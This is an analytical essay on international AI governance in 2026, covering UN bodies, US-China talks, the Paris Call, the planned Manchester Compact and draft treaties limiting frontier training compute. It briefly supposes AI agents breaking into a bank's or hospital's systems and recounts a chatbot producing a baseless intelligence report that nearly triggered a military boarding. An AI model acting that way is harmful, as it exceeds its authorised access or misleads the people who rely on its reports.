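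Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier lab should pay if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank's systems, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to shut off the lab's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of the sale. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could easily refuse. Refusing would be much more expensive if a hundred governments put the same clause in their contracts. The UN could realistically draft such a clause, since each government could adopt it without a treaty.

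The day after the summit, Guterres addressed a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also wanted AI companies to be accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are. He saw three dangers to peace: AI on the battlefield, AI-generated falsehoods, and a race driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. He told the Council it had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising the world.

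India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict and suggested that AI analysis and satellite images could help the UN anticipate crises, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). Such an open debate lets many countries speak but doesn't by itself commit them to anything. The Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security may be a more lasting change. It first met on 18 November, before the debate, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). If the group meets regularly, diplomats should at least know more about AI when an emergency reaches the Council.

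### Guterres's missing successor

Guterres made his one-year request with five weeks left in office. No successor had been chosen by 5 December, so the only indications of the next Secretary-General's position are hints from the candidates.

Rebeca Grynspan, who leads the straw polls, has the clearest record on technology. In 2025 the UN trade agency she heads published a report that urged governments to cooperate on AI and give developing countries more say. She argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidate Series* (2026) that the UN has become "very risk averse" and that the Secretary-General needs nobody's permission to mediate. Her example was the Black Sea grain initiative, which let Ukraine export food by sea without waiting for a solution to the whole conflict. Someone with this approach might try to arrange a narrow deal between Washington and Beijing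 instead of a complete framework, for instance an agreement to warn each other about AI accidents.

Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates includes AI among the eight themes of her programme, according to Al Bayan's *8 محاور في رؤية لانا نسيبة لمستقبل الأمم المتحدة* (2026). Her chances have improved, since ABC News reported that only one permanent member opposed her in the poll of 30 November, while three had opposed her ten days earlier.

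The Charter has no provision for what happens if the Security Council can't agree on a candidate for Secretary-General (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Some diplomats expect one of the UN's under-secretaries-general to serve as caretaker. A caretaker could keep the Panel and the Dialogue running, but would have little authority to press the great powers for a framework by November 2027.

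### Has the UN changed what anyone does?

Even without the power to coerce, the UN can offer evidence that all governments share, a voice for countries without AI companies, legitimacy, and training. The case for giving more countries a voice is strong. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body that Guterres set up, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never joined a discussion on AI before. This shows that the UN has widened participation, but not that the newcomers have influenced AI developers.

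The best evidence of practical effects comes from an older, less prominent programme at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. In 2021 UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and the agency then developed a method for governments to assess their own laws, skills and institutions. Chile was among the first countries to complete the assessment, and it drew on the results when it updated its national AI policy in 2024. It might have updated the policy anyway.

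There is less evidence for companies. Eight firms, including Microsoft, Lenovo and Salesforce, promised UNESCO in 2024 to apply the recommendation in their work. Their promise is hard to check because the recommendation is so general that a company can usually argue it already complies. It is hard to find a frontier developer that has delayed or altered a model because of the Panel or the Dialogue, but the Panel published its first report only in July 2026, so it is too early to call this a failure.

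The history of climate negotiations suggests what a scientific panel can achieve over a longer period. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and countries signed a framework convention in 1992. Shared evidence probably helped them agree quickly that there was a problem, but it didn't settle who should pay to solve it. Guterres told an interviewer in December 2026 that his greatest regret was the failure of that November's climate conference to agree on timely action. An AI panel could follow the same path, and it would have the added difficulty that much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them.

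The UN's approval seems to matter to the great powers, at least when it suits them. In 2024 the United States and China each put effort into a General Assembly resolution on AI and recruited more than a hundred co-sponsors, though neither resolution was binding. As in Hurd's example of the Iraq war, governments don't seek approval they consider worthless. But a government that values the UN's approval for its own proposal can still ignore the UN's criticism.

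### Autonomous weapons: a test case

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, show how the UN deals with an AI technology that the great powers want. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that is separate from the Charter. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice each of them has a veto, whereas only five countries have one in the Security Council.

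In 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2026, at a five-day conference on the convention, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed that states at least start negotiating one. Around 100 countries supported the proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how it was scaled back.

| Stage | What states would do |
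|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with weaker alternatives in brackets, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an "instrument" that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

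The Russian delegation had reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Each concession the majority made to win over Russia and the United States weakened the text, and the final version still lets any country block a binding result in 2028.

Løvold's article appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press gives a similar account in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News. It names Russia as the main obstacle and adds that the United States also wants more freedom to develop such weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

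Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could move to a forum without a veto. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for further talks on these weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The Assembly can also convene treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. Countries with autonomous weapons might likewise stay out of a treaty banning them, although it could still make the weapons less respectable. Governments also negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the convention on conventional weapons. That ban led some countries that never joined it to restrict their use of mines, as the United States did for a time.

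The comparison with autonomous weapons may be too pessimistic for AI safety in general. Generals expect autonomous weapons to help them win battles, so a ban would mean giving up an advantage. No government gains from losing control of a frontier model, so the United States and China have more to agree on. The timetable is discouraging in either case, because after more than 12 years of talks the diplomats in Geneva have agreed to two more, whereas Guterres wants a complete risk-management framework in one year.

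### Too little money and too many agencies

The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue within existing resources, just as those resources were shrinking. The UN's cash shortage affects the whole organisation, and cuts by large donors have also hit the agencies that depend on voluntary contributions. The Panel's 40 experts have other jobs, so they need staff to collect research and draft reports. If the UN can't pay for enough staff, the reports will probably be later and less detailed. Delays are a serious problem because AI models change every few months.

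The Charter gives the UN only one penalty for members that don't pay their contributions. Under Article 19, a country that owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two years can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The penalty doesn't apply in the Security Council, so a permanent member in arrears would keep its veto.

The Global Fund for AI has the same weakness. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which is nearly as much as the UN's regular budget for the year. Alphabet spent that much on capital investment every 12 days in 2025. The money could still help if it paid for training and shared computing in countries that have almost none, but the fund remained a proposal in November.

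Several UN agencies also work on AI. UNESCO deals with its ethics, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) holds a large annual summit and develops technical standards, and the UN human rights office examines surveillance. The Secretary-General's office for digital technologies handles much of the rest. The ITU's inventories have listed hundreds of AI projects across more than 40 UN bodies. Some of this is sensible specialisation, since a health ministry needs different advice from a telecoms regulator. But a small government with two officials working on AI can't attend all the meetings or fill in all the questionnaires, so the overlap most burdens the countries the UN is trying to help.

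### Duplication and authoritarian influence

Critics make a similar complaint about the Panel, that it duplicates existing work. The International AI Safety Report, which around 30 countries have backed since 2023, already summarises the research on the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads that report, also sits on the UN Panel. Defenders reply that the Panel covers more subjects, such as languages and development, and that governments are more likely to accept findings from a body they helped to create. The point about acceptance is plausible for the 118 countries that took part in none of the earlier initiatives, but the defence is less convincing for the risks of frontier models, where the two groups will read many of the same studies. The Panel could save time by adopting the other report's findings on those risks and concentrating on the subjects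 that report leaves out.

The United States raised a more fundamental objection when the Assembly appointed the Panel. Its delegate said that the Panel exceeded the UN's mandate, and that the United States wouldn't cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. This criticism doesn't fit the Panel well, because it can't take over that authority and at most two of its 40 members can be Chinese.

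The worry is more reasonable if the UN goes on to write rules. The Assembly gives every government one vote, whether or not its people elected it. In 2019, despite opposition from the United States and the EU, it voted to start work on a cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed. Human rights groups and technology companies warned that the treaty would help governments spy on critics across borders, but the Assembly adopted it in December 2024. An AI framework could also help governments silence critics, for example by requiring developers to suppress political criticism as a safety risk.

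Yet the cybercrime treaty also supports the defenders' reply, because Western governments opposed the negotiations but stayed in them and got some human rights safeguards into the text. If the United States boycotted the talks on a risk-management framework, China would have more influence over the wording, and American companies might still face the resulting rules in countries that adopted them.

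## Can agreements outside the UN get further with the United States and China?

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued in *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (2023) that those best able to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those who most want rules have the least leverage. Chesterman gave three reasons: power over AI had moved from public to private hands, governments feared that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and global institutions were bad at solving shared problems such as climate change. If this is right, a forum smaller than the UN won't help much, because the United States and China will refuse the same duties there.

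The two governments' actions in 2025 and 2026 support only part of the argument. Both regulate AI when it suits them, as China's rules for generative AI and Washington's order to Anthropic show. They mainly object to letting anyone else write the rules, so they might accept an agreement they designed themselves even if they would reject a similar one from a UN committee.

### The American position

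The Trump administration refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, although China signed it. At a Security Council debate that September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In 2026 the United States voted against the UN's Scientific Panel.

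By November 2026 Trump sounded more open to limits. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

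These remarks are compatible if a guardrail means a limit that Washington chooses and that also applies to China. An agreement among European countries and middle powers would then have little to offer Trump, since it could slow American companies without restricting Chinese ones. But his position may not be that settled. As recently as September, ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

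### The Chinese position

China says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. China risks little by taking this position, because the General Assembly can't bind it and the United States would probably block anything stronger. China also has many allies among the developing countries that make up most of the Assembly.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres's attendance at the ceremony gave the new body some of the UN's prestige. Its stated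 aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but Xinhua mentions no duties for AI developers.

China's domestic interests help explain this design. Chinese companies want customers abroad, and an organisation that trains officials in developing countries could help make their models the usual choice there. The government also controls what chatbots may say about politics, so it has reason to resist foreign inspectors who might report on those controls as well as on safety.

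In public, Xi Jinping sounds more cautious about AI than Trump. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House in September 2026, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs. Xi also said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). A leader can say these things without giving anything up. A duty that made a Chinese company delay a model would be much better evidence of China's intentions, but China hasn't yet offered one in any of these forums.

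### Direct talks in 2026

A false alarm may have brought the United States and China closer to talking about AI accidents. The commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026), writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells a CNN story of 18 September. That spring, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot reported that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

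Two days after the story appeared, Chinese and American officials met in New York for eight hours of trade talks. They also held their first dialogue on AI there, as part of the negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wang infers from the dates that the false alarm led to the plan for an incident channel. Neither government has said so, and such plans usually take longer than two days to prepare, so the story may only have made this one more urgent.

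Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote that week in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). But both governments then published summaries that mentioned AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump dislikes the term AI. The US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability.

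The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Officials' remarks are the source for most of what they reportedly agreed about AI there.

| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments, September |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September |
| "Joint guardrails" for AI | Trump's remarks, November |
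| Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks, November |
| Human involvement in all military decisions that use AI | An American official's remarks, November |

Catherine Thorbecke describes the third and fourth points in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and adds that Trump gave no details about the guardrails. The fifth comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC about it the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement after the talks included the fifth point, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work.

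In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. Bessent's version covers every military decision but has no written text. Without one, a general could read it as allowing an officer to approve a hundred AI-selected targets in an hour or as requiring an officer to study each target, and neither country can accuse the other of breaking it.

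The incident channel has a similar gap. Wang reports that in late September it was still only a concept, and that China hadn't said which office would answer a call. The two sides also hadn't agreed who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's computers and Beijing alone decided what counts as serious, it could stay silent to avoid embarrassment. Washington, with the same power, could call every suspicious login an incident and demand information about Chinese models. China has insisted on reciprocity to prevent such one-sided definitions.

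The US Trade Representative said chip exports weren't on the agenda for the September talks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the US tightened its limits on advanced AI chips for China just before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to test the truce between the two countries. So far, the direct talks have dealt with accidents but not with the AI race.

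Agreements outside the UN are still worth having. Neither the United States nor China gains if the other mistakes an AI accident for an attack, so a channel for reporting AI incidents would be useful even without penalties. It would do less to stop cheating, since a government secretly training a forbidden model wouldn't report it.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), named six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, because Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined. It leaves out the Japanese firm Sakana AI, which reduces the number of companies to nine.

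The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. They promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. The Commission's powers over unreleased models are doubtful under the AI Act, so the voluntary declaration covers models that EU law may not.

Other promises are vaguer. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company could decide that a test isn't appropriate. The signatories will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format and explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

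The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both call for urgent results in "verification", but the Canadian version omits that word from the same sentence. The omission has little practical effect, because even the versions that include the word do not create any inspectors.

Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration sets no common limit on how much risk a model may pose, so a developer could test its model, publish an alarming result and still release the model without violating it.

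### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring the United States and China into the same AI agreement. It will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham first presented Britain as an honest broker in September. In November, Burnham named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact.

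The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

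Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies. Most governments can't test a frontier model themselves, so Britain can bring this expertise to the negotiations as well as a text.

The third guardrail will be the hardest to agree on. Washington and Beijing will both worry about exposing secrets if independent experts are allowed to enter a laboratory and publish what they find. But if the experts can only read a company's own report, the guardrail will add little to what developers already publish. The G20 works by consensus, so either government can insist on the weaker version.

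The Greek news site Enikos (2026), relaying a report by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight schedule among the obstacles to an international agreement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek the agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This is risky because if the G20 talks fail in late 2027, Britain will have lost a year and still have no law. A domestic law would also have given the negotiators a working example to point to.

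### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. It is the only treaty in this group with legal duties about how governments and companies use AI. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States have signed it, but it binds only those that ratify it, and the United States hasn't. China wasn't part of the negotiations.

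Countries that ratify the convention must manage AI's risks to human rights and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. They report on their progress to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose fines. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and countries needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security.

American negotiators had pressed to leave private companies out too. The final compromise lets each country either apply the convention's duties to companies directly or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". The United States helped to weaken the treaty and then didn't ratify it.

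### The network of AI security institutes

Government institutes that test AI models formed an international network in November 2024. The ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, which takes part through the AI Office. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

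Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In 2025, for example, several institutes tested whether AI agents behaved safely in different languages. An international limit on risk would depend on such work because it would need tests that give the same result in London and Washington. If one institute finds that a model can help build a virus and another finds that it can't, governments will first argue about which test is right.

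The network can't compel a company to hand over a model, and China isn't a member. The United States takes part, which fits its pattern of joining technical work that leaves decisions to governments.

### Wide membership, strict duties or the states that matter

The routes differ in ways that their similar declarations can hide.

| Route | Members | Legal force | Main duties | Checks | United States | China |
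|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China talks | Two governments | Political promise | Hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel | None agreed | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Political promise | Disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms, share alerts | Outside testing where appropriate | Companies only | No |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | The G20, including the EU and the African Union | Probably a political promise | Four guardrails, details to come | Independent experts, if members agree | G20 member | G20 member |
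| Council of Europe convention | Open to Europe and other invited states | Binding after ratification | Protect human rights, manage risks | National oversight and reports to other parties | Signed, not ratified | No |
| Institutes' network | National institutes and the EU | None | Develop and compare tests | Joint exercises | Yes | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members | Treaty | Cooperate on AI and its governance | None announced | No | Yes |

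None of these agreements outside the UN combines wide membership and demanding duties with the participation of both the United States and China, the countries with the leading laboratories. *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) discusses part of this problem as a dilemma between breadth and depth, much like the choice between large agreements and demanding ones in Barrett's models.

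Dasdan, drawing on work by the economist Thomas Schelling, explains one reason large groups struggle. Suppose racing ahead gains a country 10 points and causes 40 points of harm, which all countries share equally. With two countries, the racer suffers 20 points, more than it gains, so it holds back. With ten countries, it suffers only 4 points, so it races.

This favours direct talks between Washington and Beijing, but the harm from AI might not be divided among countries. An engineered virus could hurt each country about as badly no matter how many countries there were. Most countries also can't take part in the AI race, so what matters is how many could build a dangerous model.

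An agreement could have many members but put the strictest duties on only a few of them. A hundred countries might promise to share incident reports, while those that host developers of the largest models also accepted outside testing. The United States and China would have to agree to these extra duties, perhaps in return for influence over the tests. Each would at least know that the duties also applied to its main rival, which seems to be the condition Trump cares about most.

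### Do many forums help or hinder?

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states benefit when international law is spread across many separate institutions. Powerful states can move to a friendlier institution when a negotiation goes badly, while weaker states struggle to form coalitions that last across all of them. Robert Keohane and David Victor were more hopeful in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They thought loosely connected institutions could adapt better than a single comprehensive one, and that groups of countries could go ahead on one issue while another was stuck.

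Recent AI diplomacy gives some support to Benvenisti and Downs. The United States opposes the UN Panel, attends the Paris meeting without signing and bargains with China in private. China praises the UN but builds its own organisation in Shanghai. Smaller powers also start their own initiatives. On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France wasn't among them, as Le Monde Informatique reported in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France launched its own call seven weeks later.

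Companies can also choose among forums. Google didn't sign the Paris Call, but it had already signed the EU's code of practice and the safety commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Meta signed the Seoul commitments but rejected the EU code and the Paris Call, which are more recent and more detailed.

But a single forum would probably have achieved less. If the only talks were those in Geneva, where any country can block a result, there would be no Paris Call. The US-China dialogue might not have started if the United States had needed to negotiate it through the UN. The newer agreements also build on the older ones. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments and gives the institutes' network a role in making test results comparable.

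The danger is greatest where several forums define the same duty differently. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, the US-China channel is meant to cover them, the Paris Call proposes a common way of classifying them, and Burnham wants companies to report them quickly. If each process defined incidents differently, a company could tell each audience only the minimum that its definition required. A shared definition would stop companies from tailoring their reports this way, and the forums could stay separate. The Paris signatories could start with the AI Act's definition, since developers that sell in Europe already have to apply it.

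### What is left for the EU and the UN

Neither the EU nor the UN takes part when Washington and Beijing bargain directly. The two governments might make a deal that protects them and leaves everyone else uninformed. If an American model disrupted power grids in Europe and China, for instance, the incident channel would let Washington warn Beijing but wouldn't require it to warn Brussels.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents gives the EU a partial remedy, because the AI Office could learn of some accidents that the United States preferred to discuss only with China. The Office also belongs to the institutes' network, and the EU is a full member of the G20, so the EU can influence both the tests and the Manchester Compact. The EU has been less united about the Paris Call, with only three of its 27 members (Finland, France and the Netherlands) on the list of 10 November.

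The UN's best opportunity would come after a deal between the two powers, when other countries had to decide whether to join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty developed this way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then won several changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. They had this influence because a treaty against the spread of weapons was worth little without their signatures. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and nearly every country has since joined.

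The EU and the UN would have less bargaining power over a deal on frontier AI, since it could work at first with only the United States and China. They would become more important as other countries gained the chips and knowledge to build dangerous models.

European governments also protected one of their own institutions in the nuclear case. Five European Community members that had no nuclear weapons delayed ratifying the treaty until there was an agreement on how international inspectors would work with Euratom, the Community's nuclear authority. Under the agreement, reached in 1973, Euratom's inspectors kept their role. The EU could ask for the same in an AI treaty, with the AI Office carrying out the checks in Europe and other inspectors confirming its findings.

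## Could a new international AI agency work?

People who call for an international AI agency often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the body that inspects chemical weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global dangers before and must now do the same for AI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti calls for a ban on superintelligence without waiting for another warning. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

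Whether an agency could work depends on its job. The proposals combine up to five functions, which need very different amounts of power.

| Function | What the agency would do | Earlier model | What it would need from the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Summarise research on AI's abilities and dangers | The UN's climate panel | Published evidence |
| Standards | Agree on tests and minimum safety rules | The UN's civil aviation agency | Cooperation from their regulators |
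| Inspection | Check data centres, developers or national regulators | IAEA | Access to sites and records |
| Joint research | Study or build advanced AI in a shared laboratory | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Money, chips and researchers |
| Limits on training | Forbid models above a certain size | Treaties that capped nuclear tests | Giving up part of their lead |

The UN's Scientific Panel already assesses research, and the network of AI security institutes develops common tests. Neither has the power to inspect data centres or stop training runs. A new agency would therefore add most by inspecting sites or limiting training. These are also the powers from which the United States and China have the most to lose. The oversight that Guterres asked for in Bridgetown could mean anything from a yearly report to a body that inspects sites.

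### Where the proposals agree and differ

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate any model trained with more than a certain number of operations. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but inspectors can count chips, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists.

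The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 operations, in a draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, from the campaign group PauseAI. A laboratory with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could pass 10^21 in under a day but would need roughly 20 years to reach 10^25. The lower threshold would put many university departments under international supervision, while the higher one, which the EU's AI Act also uses, would affect only large developers.

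The proposals also differ on what should happen above the threshold. Some would allow development if the model and its developer passed an audit, while others would reserve it for a joint international laboratory. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would create such a laboratory for models trained with more than 10^23 operations and forbid everyone, including the laboratory, from going beyond 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with no exemption for a joint laboratory. Under their treaty, national AI institutes would set the threshold and test models during development, and governments would have to pause development of any model whose risk the institutes found unacceptable.

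Another dispute is over whether developers must prove a model is safe or others must prove it is dangerous. Luca Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove their models are safe. The choice matters because the evidence is usually unclear. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations can't certify a system as safe, so strictly requiring proof of safety would stop most frontier development, while requiring proof of danger would let most of it continue.

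Some researchers prefer voluntary standards and codes because they doubt that governments will ratify a treaty soon. A compromise is a framework convention, in which states first agree on general aims and then negotiate the details in protocols. Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty because the possible harm is severe and crosses borders, but they accept that getting one may require a change in how the public and politicians see the risk.

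### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for limits on training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers could make it safe. People could keep using existing AI in the meantime. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

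An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its only initial members. They would decide everything by consensus and could add others later. The Council would appoint the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, check how their owners use them and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

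Other countries could join and suggest amendments, but they couldn't vote. Any amendment that the US and China both accepted would bind every member. The agency would be supranational for most members and intergovernmental for the two most powerful, much like a Security Council with only two members, both permanent.

The rules for a new model would depend on the size of its training run. The times in the table are calculated for 16 H100 chips running at half their maximum speed.

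| Operations | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The agency sees the code and data, American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars | More than two years |

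The draft's upper limit on training computation is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the draft would allow. Developers could keep running such models, but they couldn't train new ones with that much computation or use more than 10^23 operations to improve an existing one.

Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a facility it had declared to the agency. Inspectors would monitor these facilities and the factories that make AI chips. A small country's university would need written permission from an American and a Chinese official to train a medium-sized language model. It's hard to imagine France or India accepting this unless they too feared that AI could cause human extinction.

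The draft also bans research on better training methods, which would undermine a limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10^24 operations would need an eighty-first as many after four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in nine days instead of two years. The agency would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Such oversight may be feasible, since Scher and colleagues estimate from the contributor lists of published models that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers. But a new method can begin as an idea in one person's notebook, and inspectors are much less likely to find that idea than a data centre.

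If a country suspected another of secret work, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so if American satellites found what looked like a hidden data centre in China, the Chinese government could veto the visit.

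The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, handles refusals better. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Even this right has proved hard to use, since no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting the United States and China each run their own verification with spies, satellites and inspectors. The Technical Body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Each government would have to trust the agency to pass on the data, but wouldn't need to trust its judgement. This suits the two rivals, but other members would depend on what those two governments chose to tell them.

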